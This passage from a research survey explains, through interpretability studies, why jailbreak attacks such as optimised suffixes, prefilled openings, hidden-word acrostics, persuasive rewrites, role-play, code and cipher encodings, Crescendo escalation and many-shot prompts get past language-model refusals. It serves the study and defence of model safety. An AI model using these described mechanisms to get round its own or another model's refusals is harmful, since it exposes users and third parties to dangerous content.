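Together with the knockouts, this is strong causal evidence that suffixes work through attention at the template tokens. The evidence for a link to the refusal direction is weaker. Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes but not which directions it strengthens or weakens, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how their findings relate to earlier work on directions. Diverted attention could plausibly lower the refusal signal and so let the answer begin, but these experiments do not test that whole sequence.

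A more direct test would start with a successful jailbreak and look for the internal change that restores refusal. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for this called LOCA, which searches for the smallest set of interpretable changes to the model's activations that makes the model refuse. LOCA analyzes each jailbreak separately, which is useful because different attacks may strengthen or suppress different concepts, and an average over many prompts could hide those differences.

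### Why the first words matter

To force an opening, an attacker can use the prompt to ask the model to begin agreeably, as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. The attacker can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue, which is called *prefilling*. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some commercial interfaces have offered it as a feature.

Requesting an agreeable opening and prefilling one must differ internally. The request is part of the prompt, so it can change the activations at the template tokens. Prefilled words come after those tokens and cannot affect them, so any refusal signal that the plain harmful request produces there remains at full strength. But the prefill has already supplied the words that the signal would normally determine.

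Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that losing control of those few words is so damaging because safety training mainly changes the beginning of an answer. To test this, they paired the Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B chat models with the base models each was trained from. They gave each pair the same 330 harmful requests, along with harmful answers written by another model, and compared the two models' predictions at every token of those answers.

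Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another. At position k in the answer,

D(k) = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the chat model gives a token and q is the probability from the base model, given the same request and the same preceding words. If the two models make identical predictions, D(k) is 0.

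Suppose there were only two possible next words, one that starts a refusal and one that agrees. At the first position, the base model gives the refusal word a probability of 10 per cent and the chat model gives it 99 per cent. Using natural logarithms,

D = 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.10) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.90) ≈ 2.22

Later in a harmful answer, the base model might give a refusal word a probability of 40 per cent and the chat model 50 per cent, a divergence of only about 0.02. Safety training would then have changed the first prediction greatly but the later one only slightly.

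Qi and colleagues found that, in both pairs of base and chat models they studied, the two models' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the next tokens much as the base model would.

They also showed how much of a model's apparent safety can come from its opening words. Llama 2 7B's chat version began with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96.1 per cent of the harmful requests. The researchers then supplied refusal openings to the base models, which had received no safety training:

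| Base model | Harmful answers, no supplied opening | Opening: "I apologize" | Opening: "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining makes help unlikely to follow an apology, so safety training can produce mostly safe behaviour just by making the apology likely.

Conversely, when Qi and colleagues prefilled the chat models' answers with the start of a harmful one, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as they supplied more tokens. Since they changed only the opening, these experiments show that the opening affects what follows. The divergence measurements are descriptive. None of this work examined activations, so it doesn't show what happens to the refusal direction after a prefilled opening.

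Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods encourage this shallowness. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts by helping with a crime and then changes course. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model for answers it generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little training in how to recover from one.

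Fine-tuning provides further evidence of this weakness. Researchers trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six updates to its weights. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of its answers. This is consistent with the model's earlier refusals having depended on a small amount of training at those positions.

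Shallow training may also explain why optimised suffixes are comparatively easy to find. The search for a suffix usually aims only to make an agreeable opening likely, and a shallowly trained model will often continue from there. The knockout results complicate this explanation, because suffixes still affected the outcome when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the opening themselves.

Safety training can affect later parts of an answer too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training schedule with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across 200 unsafe answers, the staged schedule suppressed the tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models trained on the staged schedule also resisted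 prefilling better. This fits the account by Qi and colleagues, although other effects of the schedule may have contributed to the improvement.

A model may still detect the harm in an answer while continuing it. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer grows longer, but researchers can read them mainly when they insert the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. These tokens are absent from the middle of an answer, which may be part of why detecting harm there so rarely leads to a refusal.

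### A refusal delayed until the end of a sentence

Researchers at Anthropic traced a late refusal step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The prompt contained an innocent phrase whose first letters spelled "bomb", followed by an instruction to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and a sentence of instructions before declining to continue.

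The researchers used *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each active feature contributed to a particular word of the output. When a user asked openly for the same instructions, features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. Those features then activated others for harmful requests, which led to a refusal.

With the hidden word, the first step never took place. The graph indicated that separate groups of features each promoted a letter or two of "bomb", and that their effects combined only in the output probabilities. Although "bomb" was the first word of the answer, the model did not represent the whole word internally until it had written it, so there was nothing yet to set off a refusal.

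The model did not stop even after the word "bomb" appeared. It still had to connect the word with the earlier request for instructions, and the features for making a bomb were not yet active. Two features that might have signalled a harmful request reached only about 30 and 10 per cent of their maximum levels on the open request.

To test this explanation, the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at the word "bomb". Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely outcome. This supports the idea that the model had not connected the bomb with the request to make one. However, the researchers set the bomb-making feature to ten times the level it reached naturally later in the answer, so the result may overstate how easily that connection would have stopped the model.

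The connection formed once the answer restated what the user wanted. By then the model was in the middle of a sentence, with only about a 5 per cent chance of breaking off to refuse. After the full stop, features that mark the start of a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests to produce "However", followed by a refusal. When the researchers asked for an answer without punctuation, the model continued for longer.

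The role of the sentence boundary is not fully understood. Switching off the new-sentence features kept the model complying, but only if the researchers let its attention patterns change in response. When they held attention fixed, the model refused directly, without the "However". The boundary therefore matters partly because it changes the model's attention patterns, an effect that attribution graphs do not trace.

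This attack involved more than one of the proposed routes. At first the model did not detect that the request was harmful. Later it detected the harm but was slow to act on it. This second stage resembles prefilling, except that the model wrote the harmful opening itself. Choi and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST describe a similar delay when models are given unfinished harmful sentences, which they continue unsafely before refusing.

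Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which the same pressure towards grammatical coherence favoured refusal. The model refused a prompt that spelled "bomb" as separate letters. It also refused a harmless version that asked how to detect a bomb, and its answer implied that the user wanted to create one. The graph suggested that the opening of the refusal had pushed the rest of the sentence towards naming something forbidden. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence correctly mentioned bomb detection.

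Anthropic describes this follow-up as preliminary and could not explain from its graphs why the model refused in the first place. The original case, a single prompt on a single model, shows that a refusal can be delayed until the end of a sentence, but not how common this is in other attacks or newer models.

### When refusal fades during reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer. This gives them more opportunity to notice harm, but it also puts a long stretch of text between the request and the point where a refusal has to begin. Yin, Leong and colleagues studied what happens over that stretch in a range of open reasoning models in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025).

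Researchers trained a probe for refusal on 256 examples of harmful requests that were refused and ordinary requests that were answered, then applied it to each token of the chain of thought. In models that performed poorly on safety tests, the refusal score rose, stayed high for much of the reasoning, and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are the template tokens that close the reasoning and introduce the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

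Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe, like other comparisons of refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, may be detecting harm rather than an intention to refuse. Either way, the activations contain safety-relevant information during the reasoning, and that information has much less influence by the time the answer begins.

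The drop is a correlational finding, but Yin and colleagues also intervened in two ways. First, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, which reduced the drop and led to more refusals. Then they looked for attention heads whose output lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Removing 3 per cent of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent. Two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with a marked drop (7 and 8 billion parameters) normally gave harmful answers to 19 to 38 per cent of requests, depending on the model and the test set.

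The head experiment shows that these heads can influence refusal, but it is weaker evidence that they cause the drop. The researchers chose the heads because their outputs counted against refusal on the probe, and removing such heads could make a model refuse more often whatever caused the original failure. They also warn that a head may serve several purposes and that other parts of a model can compensate for its loss.

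This partly follows the same route as the suffix attacks. The model represents something about the harm, but the refusal signal is low at the template tokens, and attention at those tokens plays a part. But the causes differ. In reasoning models, the signal also drops on plain harmful requests, without an attack, and differences between models suggest that training strongly influences the drop.

The roles of the heads may also differ. In Qwen 1.8B, the suffix drew attention away from the request in heads that normally strengthen refusal, while Yin and colleagues identified heads that weaken refusal. Neither study tested whether a suffix and a long chain of thought affect the same heads, so a defence that restores attention to the request might do little for a reasoning model that has already recognised the harm.

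## Which attacks keep the model from recognising harm?

Optimised suffixes and forced openings leave the harmful request clearly stated in the prompt. Other attacks reword it, encode it or spread it over a conversation, which makes it less clear whether the model represents the request as harmful. To test this, researchers have measured harmfulness and refusal separately for the same jailbreak prompts.

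### Scoring three kinds of jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues used their comparison of group centres to score jailbreak prompts that relied on GCG suffixes, persuasive rewrites, or ready-made templates into which an attacker inserts the request. Their example template is a role-play. They averaged the scores over all the model's layers. A positive harmfulness score means that a prompt is closer to harmful than to harmless requests at the instruction-end position. A positive refusal score means that it is closer to refused than to accepted requests at the last template token.

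Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero, which means the model represented the rewritten request as harmless. The paper does not state which model the plotted prompts came from or how many there were, so the plot does not show how common either pattern is.

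Results from the Latent Guard detector give a better idea of frequency. The detector flags a prompt whenever its harmfulness score is positive. Its accuracy on successful jailbreaks is therefore the share of them in which the harm signal survived:

| Model | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

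Suffixes rarely kept any of the three models from recognising harm. Persuasion did so in more than half of the successful attacks on Llama 2, but in only a quarter of those on Qwen2. On Qwen2, templates did so more often than persuasion. The same kind of attack may therefore work by suppressing refusal in one model and harm recognition in another.

Persuasive rewrites are also hard for separate safety classifiers to recognise. One such classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of the rewrites that had worked on Llama 2 and 17.8 per cent of those that had worked on Qwen2.

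Where the request appears in the prompt may explain some of these differences. The printed template puts the original request last, so the instruction-end position falls on the final word of an undisguised harmful sentence. A persuasive rewrite no longer contains that sentence. But placement can't explain all of the differences, because a suffix also puts other text at the measured token, and the harm signal nearly always remained.

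### Three attacks on one plane

Chua and colleagues plotted successful jailbreaks with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other. They used layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the two directions are almost at right angles and a prompt can easily score high on one and low on the other. The paper doesn't give how many jailbreaks they plotted.

The three attacks were DAN, a well-known kind of role-play prompt; PAIR, the automated rewriting method; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as code to complete.

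| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN (role-play) | High | Low |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Below zero | High |
| CodeAttack (code) | Near the harmless level | Near the harmless level |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |

The harmfulness results also held at layers other than 27. DAN prompts activated the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28, as plain harmful requests did, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero throughout the network. PAIR prompts were negative at nearly every layer, further from the harmful group than ordinary harmless prompts were. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR produces text resembling educational or safety-minded questions.

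However, the PAIR signal was most negative in the first few and last few layers. In the earliest layers, the model has barely begun to combine words into an overall meaning, so a strongly negative value there probably reflects wording more than a judgement about harm.

The attacks separated less clearly in Qwen 2.5 7B. CodeAttack prompts again overlapped with harmless ones, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high values on both axes, with DAN closer to the plain harmful requests. Elsewhere the paper states that PAIR drove the harmfulness signal below zero in both models. This is hard to reconcile with PAIR's moderate to high values here, unless the two statements refer to different layers or scales.

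Chua and colleagues also computed the directions in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, but report no attack measurements for these models. The three-way pattern therefore comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

### When the refusal signal is high and the model still answers

Successful PAIR attacks are hard to reconcile with the idea that a refusal direction determines whether the model refuses, because the refusal signal was high at layer 27. In their list of contributions, Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but their PAIR result contradicts this. The claim in their abstract, that attacks suppress either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction, is more accurate.

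In steering experiments, adding the refusal direction made Llama 3 8B refuse even harmless requests. A strong enough refusal signal in the middle layers can therefore apparently cause refusal without a harm signal. This is evidence against the explanation that refusal needs both signals and that losing the harm signal is enough to prevent it.

A more likely explanation is that layer 27 is the wrong place to measure the refusal decision. The most effective refusal directions in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B came from around layer 11, and layer 27 is close to the end of a 32-layer network. A PAIR prompt could fail to trigger the refusal mechanism in the middle layers and still score high on a late direction that partly tracks tone. A cautious, educational prompt might well produce the hedging and formality that other researchers have linked to the refusal direction. The written analysis reports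 PAIR's harmfulness signal across layers but not its refusal signal, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

PAIR might also leave this refusal direction active while weakening others, since Wollschläger and colleagues found several that influence refusal independently. Whichever explanation is right, a high projection on one refusal direction at one late layer is not sufficient for refusal. To show what is missing, researchers would have to intervene, for example by strengthening the middle-layer refusal signal or the harm signal while the model processes a PAIR prompt and checking whether it then refuses. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chua and colleagues did this for rewritten requests. Chua and colleagues did build a training method on their measurements, but it is a less direct test because it changes the model's weights.

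### Harm signals that return in the answer

A model that missed the harm in a prompt may still detect it in its own answer. To measure this, Chua and colleagues used their second pair of directions, which they had computed from the opening tokens of answers:

answer-side harmfulness direction = average over harmful answers − average over harmless answers

answer-side refusal direction = average over refusals − average over harmful answers

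Since the model would normally refuse the harmful prompts, the researchers obtained the harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction found in the prompt.

In Llama 3.1 8B, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on both answer-side directions and clustered with the answers to plain harmful requests. For PAIR, the harm signal was thus absent at the end of the prompt but strong once the model had started answering. Answers to CodeAttack prompts were distinguishable from harmless ones but showed only moderate activation. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

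Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change its response. This fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the request as harmful only after spelling out what the user wanted.

The return of the refusal signal is harder to interpret than the return of the harm signal. The answer-side refusal direction is constructed to point away from harmful answers and towards refusals, so successful jailbreak answers, which are harmful, should score low on it. DAN and PAIR answers scored high. The researchers measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, which could pick out a brief warning or hedge in an otherwise compliant answer.

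The choice of token may also explain a discrepancy for CodeAttack. The answer-side refusal signal in Llama was moderate at its peak, but the layer-by-layer averages were negative from layer 24 onwards.

A genuine harm signal in the answer does not show that the model recognised the harm in the prompt, because the signal may come only from the harmful text the model has just written.

### What a low harm signal can mean

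When a rewritten request produces a low harm signal, the model may have missed the harm. But the rewriting may also have made the request less harmful, so a lower signal would be correct, or the measurement may have failed because the prompt is unlike the examples used to find the harm direction.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to take the last possibility seriously. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate malicious from ordinary prompts in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had been trained on, but far less accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, one probe classified 29.0 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench as malicious, and a probe trained on a different dataset classified 7.5 per cent as malicious.

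To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 99.5 per cent of the original AdvBench requests but only 20.6 per cent of the harmless versions, and labelled the rest malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to 96.0 per cent. Much of what the probe had learned was evidently the phrasing of harmful requests in that dataset.

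Chua and colleagues also took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, and their harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Their harmfulness direction could therefore partly reflect AdvBench's phrasing. PAIR rewords requests, so it would lower that part of the signal even if the model still recognised the harm.

The harmfulness direction has better support than an ordinary probe, because a direction that encoded only phrasing would be unlikely to change the answers in the reply inversion task. The task shows that raising the signal changes the model's judgement, but it used ordinary requests, so it does not show that every harmful prompt raises the signal.

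Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem with Latent Guard. On a moderation dataset released by OpenAI, which consists mostly of offensive text without a clear instruction, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5 per cent of the unsafe sexual content. After the researchers added about 50 examples from the same category to the harmful group, it detected 94.1 per cent. The Llama 3 version improved from 27.1 to 93.3 per cent.

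This suggests that the information was already in the activations and that the original detector missed it because its group centre was in the wrong place. However, the reported figures cover only unsafe texts, so the improved detectors might also have flagged harmless texts from the same source. Still, a low score isn't enough to show that a model has failed to recognise harm.

A more direct test would be to ask the model the reply inversion question about jailbreak prompts. If the model complied with a persuasive rewrite but answered that it could cause harm, the low harmfulness score would probably be a measurement failure. An answer of "No" would support the view that rewriting prevents recognition, though someone would still need to check whether the rewritten request was as harmful as the original.

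### Encoded requests

A model may not understand an encoded request at all. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its models could decode ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 either. Base64 requests sometimes succeeded with larger models. About 21 per cent of the answers from Qwen 2.5 14B, and 18 per cent of those from the 32B version, passed the study's threshold for harmful content.

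*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five open models on 2,100 prompts in altered forms. Encodings and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, reduced harmful answers almost to zero, but the models also failed to understand the prompts much more often. Adding emoji or invisible characters left comprehension largely intact, and the effect on harmful answers varied between models. As with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64, some of the models' apparent safety may come from failing to understand the text.

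*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* proposes a way to separate these effects. The 2026 paper compares harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes, in three forms: plain text, encoded text inside a template that explains the encoding, and the same template around ordinary text. The last form isolates the effect of the template. The main measure is

Δ = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

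Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful encoded requests and 88 per cent of harmless ones. It looks safe if researchers test only the harmful requests, but the difference between the two rates, Δ, is just 2 percentage points. The model is refusing requests because of their format and hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless content.

Internal measurements need the same control. Chua and colleagues compared CodeAttack with ordinary harmless conversations, not with harmless requests in the same code format. CodeAttack prompts could therefore be near the harmless group because they contain code. Finding the same harmfulness projection for harmful and harmless code prompts would be better evidence that the direction contains no information about the hidden request. Chua and colleagues suggest including encoded attacks among the prompts used to compute the directions.

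CodeAttack does not seem to work by keeping the model from understanding the request, since the model has to recover the request to give a relevant harmful answer. The attack was also more effective against larger models. Its average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.69 with the 70B version, and from 0.42 with Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.63 with the 72B version. Better comprehension may make the attack more effective, as Wei and colleagues found for Base64. The model could plausibly work out what the code asks for only as it writes the answer, which would explain why a harm signal appears in the answer and not at the end of the prompt.

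Existing harm probes can work on encoded text if the model has learned to read the encoding. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to use ciphers that replace individual characters, then applied probes trained on the original models, without retraining the probes. These reached an AUROC of about 98.85 per cent, meaning they scored a randomly chosen harmful exchange higher than a randomly chosen harmless one almost 99 per cent of the time.

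This suggests that once a model understands a cipher, it represents harmful meaning much as it does in plain text. If a probe finds a low harm signal on encoded text, the more plausible reason is therefore that the model didn't understand the text, rather than that the probe fails on any strange input. But He and colleagues scored whole exchanges, including the model's answers, so their result doesn't establish that the model recognises the harm before it begins to answer. A model may also understand a cipher it was fine-tuned on better than an encoding explained in a prompt.

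### Attacks spread over a conversation

A multi-turn attack may contain no single message that the model ought to recognise as harmful. Crescendo, the best-studied example, begins with harmless questions and refers back to the model's own answers as it moves towards the attacker's goal. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examined how Crescendo affects Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content.

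Hardening the model with circuit breakers did much less against Crescendo than against other attacks. Across ten harmful goals, with 20 automated attempts at each, Crescendo succeeded 64.2 per cent of the time against the original model and 54.2 per cent against the hardened one. In the developers' own tests of circuit breakers, single-message attacks that the model had not seen in training succeeded only 3.8 per cent of the time on average.

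To see why, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful jailbreak conversations. They varied how many of the preceding turns the model received before the final harmful answer. The answer itself stayed the same, so any change in the model's activations on it had to come from the context.

The researchers classified each token of the answer with a probe trained on answers from 2,400 harmful exchanges and 2,400 ordinary ones. The probe was at least 99.7 per cent accurate on tokens held back from training. As the preceding conversation grew longer, the share of answer tokens that the probe classed as harmful tended to fall in both models. In four of the five conversations, most of the drop came when the researchers restored just one earlier turn.

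Further comparisons narrowed down the cause:

- Putting the whole conversation into one user message gave almost the same result, so the division into turns was not responsible.
- Preventing the final answer from attending to the model's earlier answers made more tokens look harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others.
- Replacing the conversation with a direct statement of the harmful goal consistently made many more tokens look harmful.

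Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo's messages each lack an explicitly harmful context, which keeps the model's representations in a region associated with harmless text. By the last turn, the model has enough context to give a harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless. If so, Crescendo suppresses harm recognition more completely than PAIR, because PAIR's harm signal returned during the answer.

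The comparison between the two attacks is rough because the studies used different probes and models. The Crescendo probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so it might misclassify a long conversation even if the model recognised the harm. None of the comparisons tested this by putting an unrelated harmless conversation of similar length before the same answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may be detecting some other difference between the training data and Crescendo. They did not measure refusal separately or raise the harm signal to see whether refusal returned.

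### Many-example prompts

Many-example prompts make harmful answers more likely, and this effect is well documented. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated in Llama 3.1 8B an earlier finding that the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, a measure of how improbable it is, follows a power law in the number of examples. Each doubling of the number of examples reduces the negative log-likelihood by the same proportion.

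In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a matching change inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed 1 to 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and projected the final token's activation onto a two-dimensional map, which they had fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of examples rose from one to two, four, eight and 16, the activations moved progressively from the harmful region to a separate cluster on the harmless side.

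The map does not show whether the model stopped recognising the harm. The map's harmful prompts are also the ones a safety-trained model refuses, so movement across it could reflect a loss of harm recognition, a loss of refusal or both. If the final token belongs to the chat template, the results of Zhao and colleagues would make a loss of refusal the more likely explanation.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing the examples to a brief course of fine-tuning:

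change in activation ≈ −(η / N) × sum over the N examples of the effect of one training step on each

Here η is the step size. The derivation assumes that the examples act like training data, so it doesn't show that they do. The formula also divides by N, which averages the examples' effects. If those effects are similar, the average stays about the same as more examples are added, so the formula alone doesn't explain why the attack gets stronger. Chen and colleagues also describe an update that accumulates from one token to the next, which could explain the increase.

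In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests left its harmfulness score almost unchanged. If many-example prompts work like fine-tuning, they should lower the refusal score and leave the harmfulness score high, as suffixes do. Measuring both scores as the number of examples rises from 1 to 16 would test this.

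## Do the attack families share one mechanism?

Studies that scored attacks one at a time found differences between families. For example, suffixes mostly lower the refusal signal, while persuasive rewrites sometimes lower the harm signal. Two broader comparisons reached opposite conclusions about whether the families share a mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that a correction computed from one type of jailbreak restores refusals against many others, which suggests a shared mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on some attacks often fail to predict whether others will succeed, and concluded that attacks exploit different features. Both groups drew heavily on the jailbreaks collected by Wei and colleagues, so the choice of attacks probably doesn't explain the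 disagreement.

### One attack's vector can undo another

Ball and colleagues combined 26 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests. Their main experiments used four older chat models that many jailbreaks work on: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They left out Base64, ROT13 and multi-turn attacks, so their results provide little evidence about those attacks.

For each type that worked on a model, they computed a *jailbreak vector* from 282 pairs of prompts:

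v = average over requests of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

Both activations come from the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. The two prompts in a pair contain the same request, so its topic largely cancels out and v captures what the jailbreak adds.

Within each model, all the jailbreak vectors had positive cosine similarities with one another, averaging between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. Ball and colleagues also computed two control vectors, one from translating the requests into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and one for happiness. Both were less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, although the difference was smaller in MPT.

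To test whether the similarity matters, they took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted one vector at a time from the activations of every token. The success rate without steering was therefore 100 per cent. They scaled all vectors to the same length and included a random vector of that length, since any large disturbance might spoil a harmful answer.

| Model | Average success after subtracting a jailbreak vector (lowest to highest) | After subtracting a random vector |
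|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.0–13.1% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.0–13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.0–0.8% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 0.0–10.7% | 71.4% |

These averages include each vector's effect on its own type of jailbreak, but excluding it raises the highest average only from 13.9 to 15.0 per cent. The vector from GCG suffixes, which are mostly unreadable strings, stopped every example of every type in both Vicuna models and in Qwen. The weakest pairing was in MPT, where 55 per cent of the attacks that restrict writing style still succeeded against a vector from prompts asking for an encyclopaedia article.

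Ball and colleagues also tested the reverse by adding the vectors to harmful requests. The models then gave harmful answers to between 27 and 93 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 19 per cent with a random vector. So whatever the vectors contain is often enough to prevent refusal.

Subtracting a vector from every token can harm a model's general ability. It lowered MMLU accuracy by as much as 16 percentage points in Qwen, where transfer was near-perfect, compared with at most 2.8 points in the Vicuna models and MPT. Even so, most jailbreak vectors produced direct refusals, while the random vector sometimes produced answers that no longer addressed the question.

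The jailbreak vectors worked far better at layers 15 to 25 of Qwen than at layer 4, where they left attack success at 63 to 74 per cent, little better than the random vector's 77 per cent. This fits the other evidence that middle layers set up refusal.

Ball and colleagues found similar transfer in three Llama models that were more resistant to jailbreaks, but only two or three attack types worked often enough on each model to test. The samples were also small, with 37 to 50 successful jailbreaks per model.

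### How much of the shared effect is about harm?

One possible explanation is that all these jailbreaks lower the harm signal and that subtracting any of their vectors raises it again. To test this, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions written by ChatGPT. The harmless versions kept most of the words and the sentence structure, so the direction should depend less on phrasing. In every main model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from this direction.

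They then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector, as ablation removes a direction from an activation, and steered again with what remained. If the vectors worked only by restoring the harm signal, the remainder should work no better than a random vector.

| Model | Success with the full vector | With harmfulness removed | With a random vector | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
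| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% | 69% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 3% |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, divides the rise in attack success by the gap between the full vector and the random one. A value of 100 per cent would mean that the vector left after removing the harmfulness direction did no better than the random one. Removing that direction raised success by 29 to 46 percentage points in three models but by only 2 points in MPT, where something else accounts for nearly all the transfer.

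MPT's result could also reflect a poor measurement. Ball and colleagues give one example per model of adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless question. Three of the four models refused, but MPT gave a disclaimer and then answered. A direction that barely causes refusal may not capture much of what MPT uses to recognise harm, so removing it would change little. They acknowledge that a single direction may miss part of how any of the models represents harmfulness.

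The averages also hide large differences between attacks. In Qwen, subtracting what remained of the vector for a style-restricting attack still reduced success to 3 per cent, while subtracting the remainder for the encyclopaedia attack left it at 85 per cent. In Vicuna 13B, success ranged from 10 to 71 per cent depending on the attack. Some attacks therefore appear to share little with the rest beyond the harmfulness component, while others appear to share more. The style-restricting vector kept most of its effect in all four models. This attack limits the words and punctuation the model may use, so its vector may partly encode the style of the answer, and subtracting it may favour the style of a normal refusal.

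Removing the harmfulness direction made the jailbreak vectors only slightly less similar to each other, even in the models where it greatly weakened the transfer. This can happen when the vectors share a large component unrelated to harm. For example, if two jailbreak vectors are (−3, 6, 2) and (−3, 6, −2), and only the first number measures harmfulness, their cosine is 41/49, or about 0.84. Setting the first number to zero lowers the cosine only to 32/40, or 0.80, because most of the similarity comes from the second number, which might represent prompt length.

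The residual test also can't separate a loss of harm recognition from a weaker refusal signal, because the models refuse most of the harmful requests used to find the "harmfulness" direction. Ball and colleagues did not run anything like the reply inversion task, so that direction may contain both signals.

### Probes that often fail on new attacks

Kirch and colleagues tested five models on 300 harmful requests, each written plainly and with 35 different attacks, for a total of 10,800 prompts per model. They then trained probes on activations at the final prompt token, averaged over all layers, to predict whether the model would give a harmful answer. One kind of probe was linear. The other two, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a small transformer, can also learn curved boundaries between success and failure.

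The probes predicted success fairly well when their training data included examples of every attack. For a harder test, Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. The ranges below cover the three kinds of probe, and random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy on known attacks | Mean accuracy on left-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
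| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
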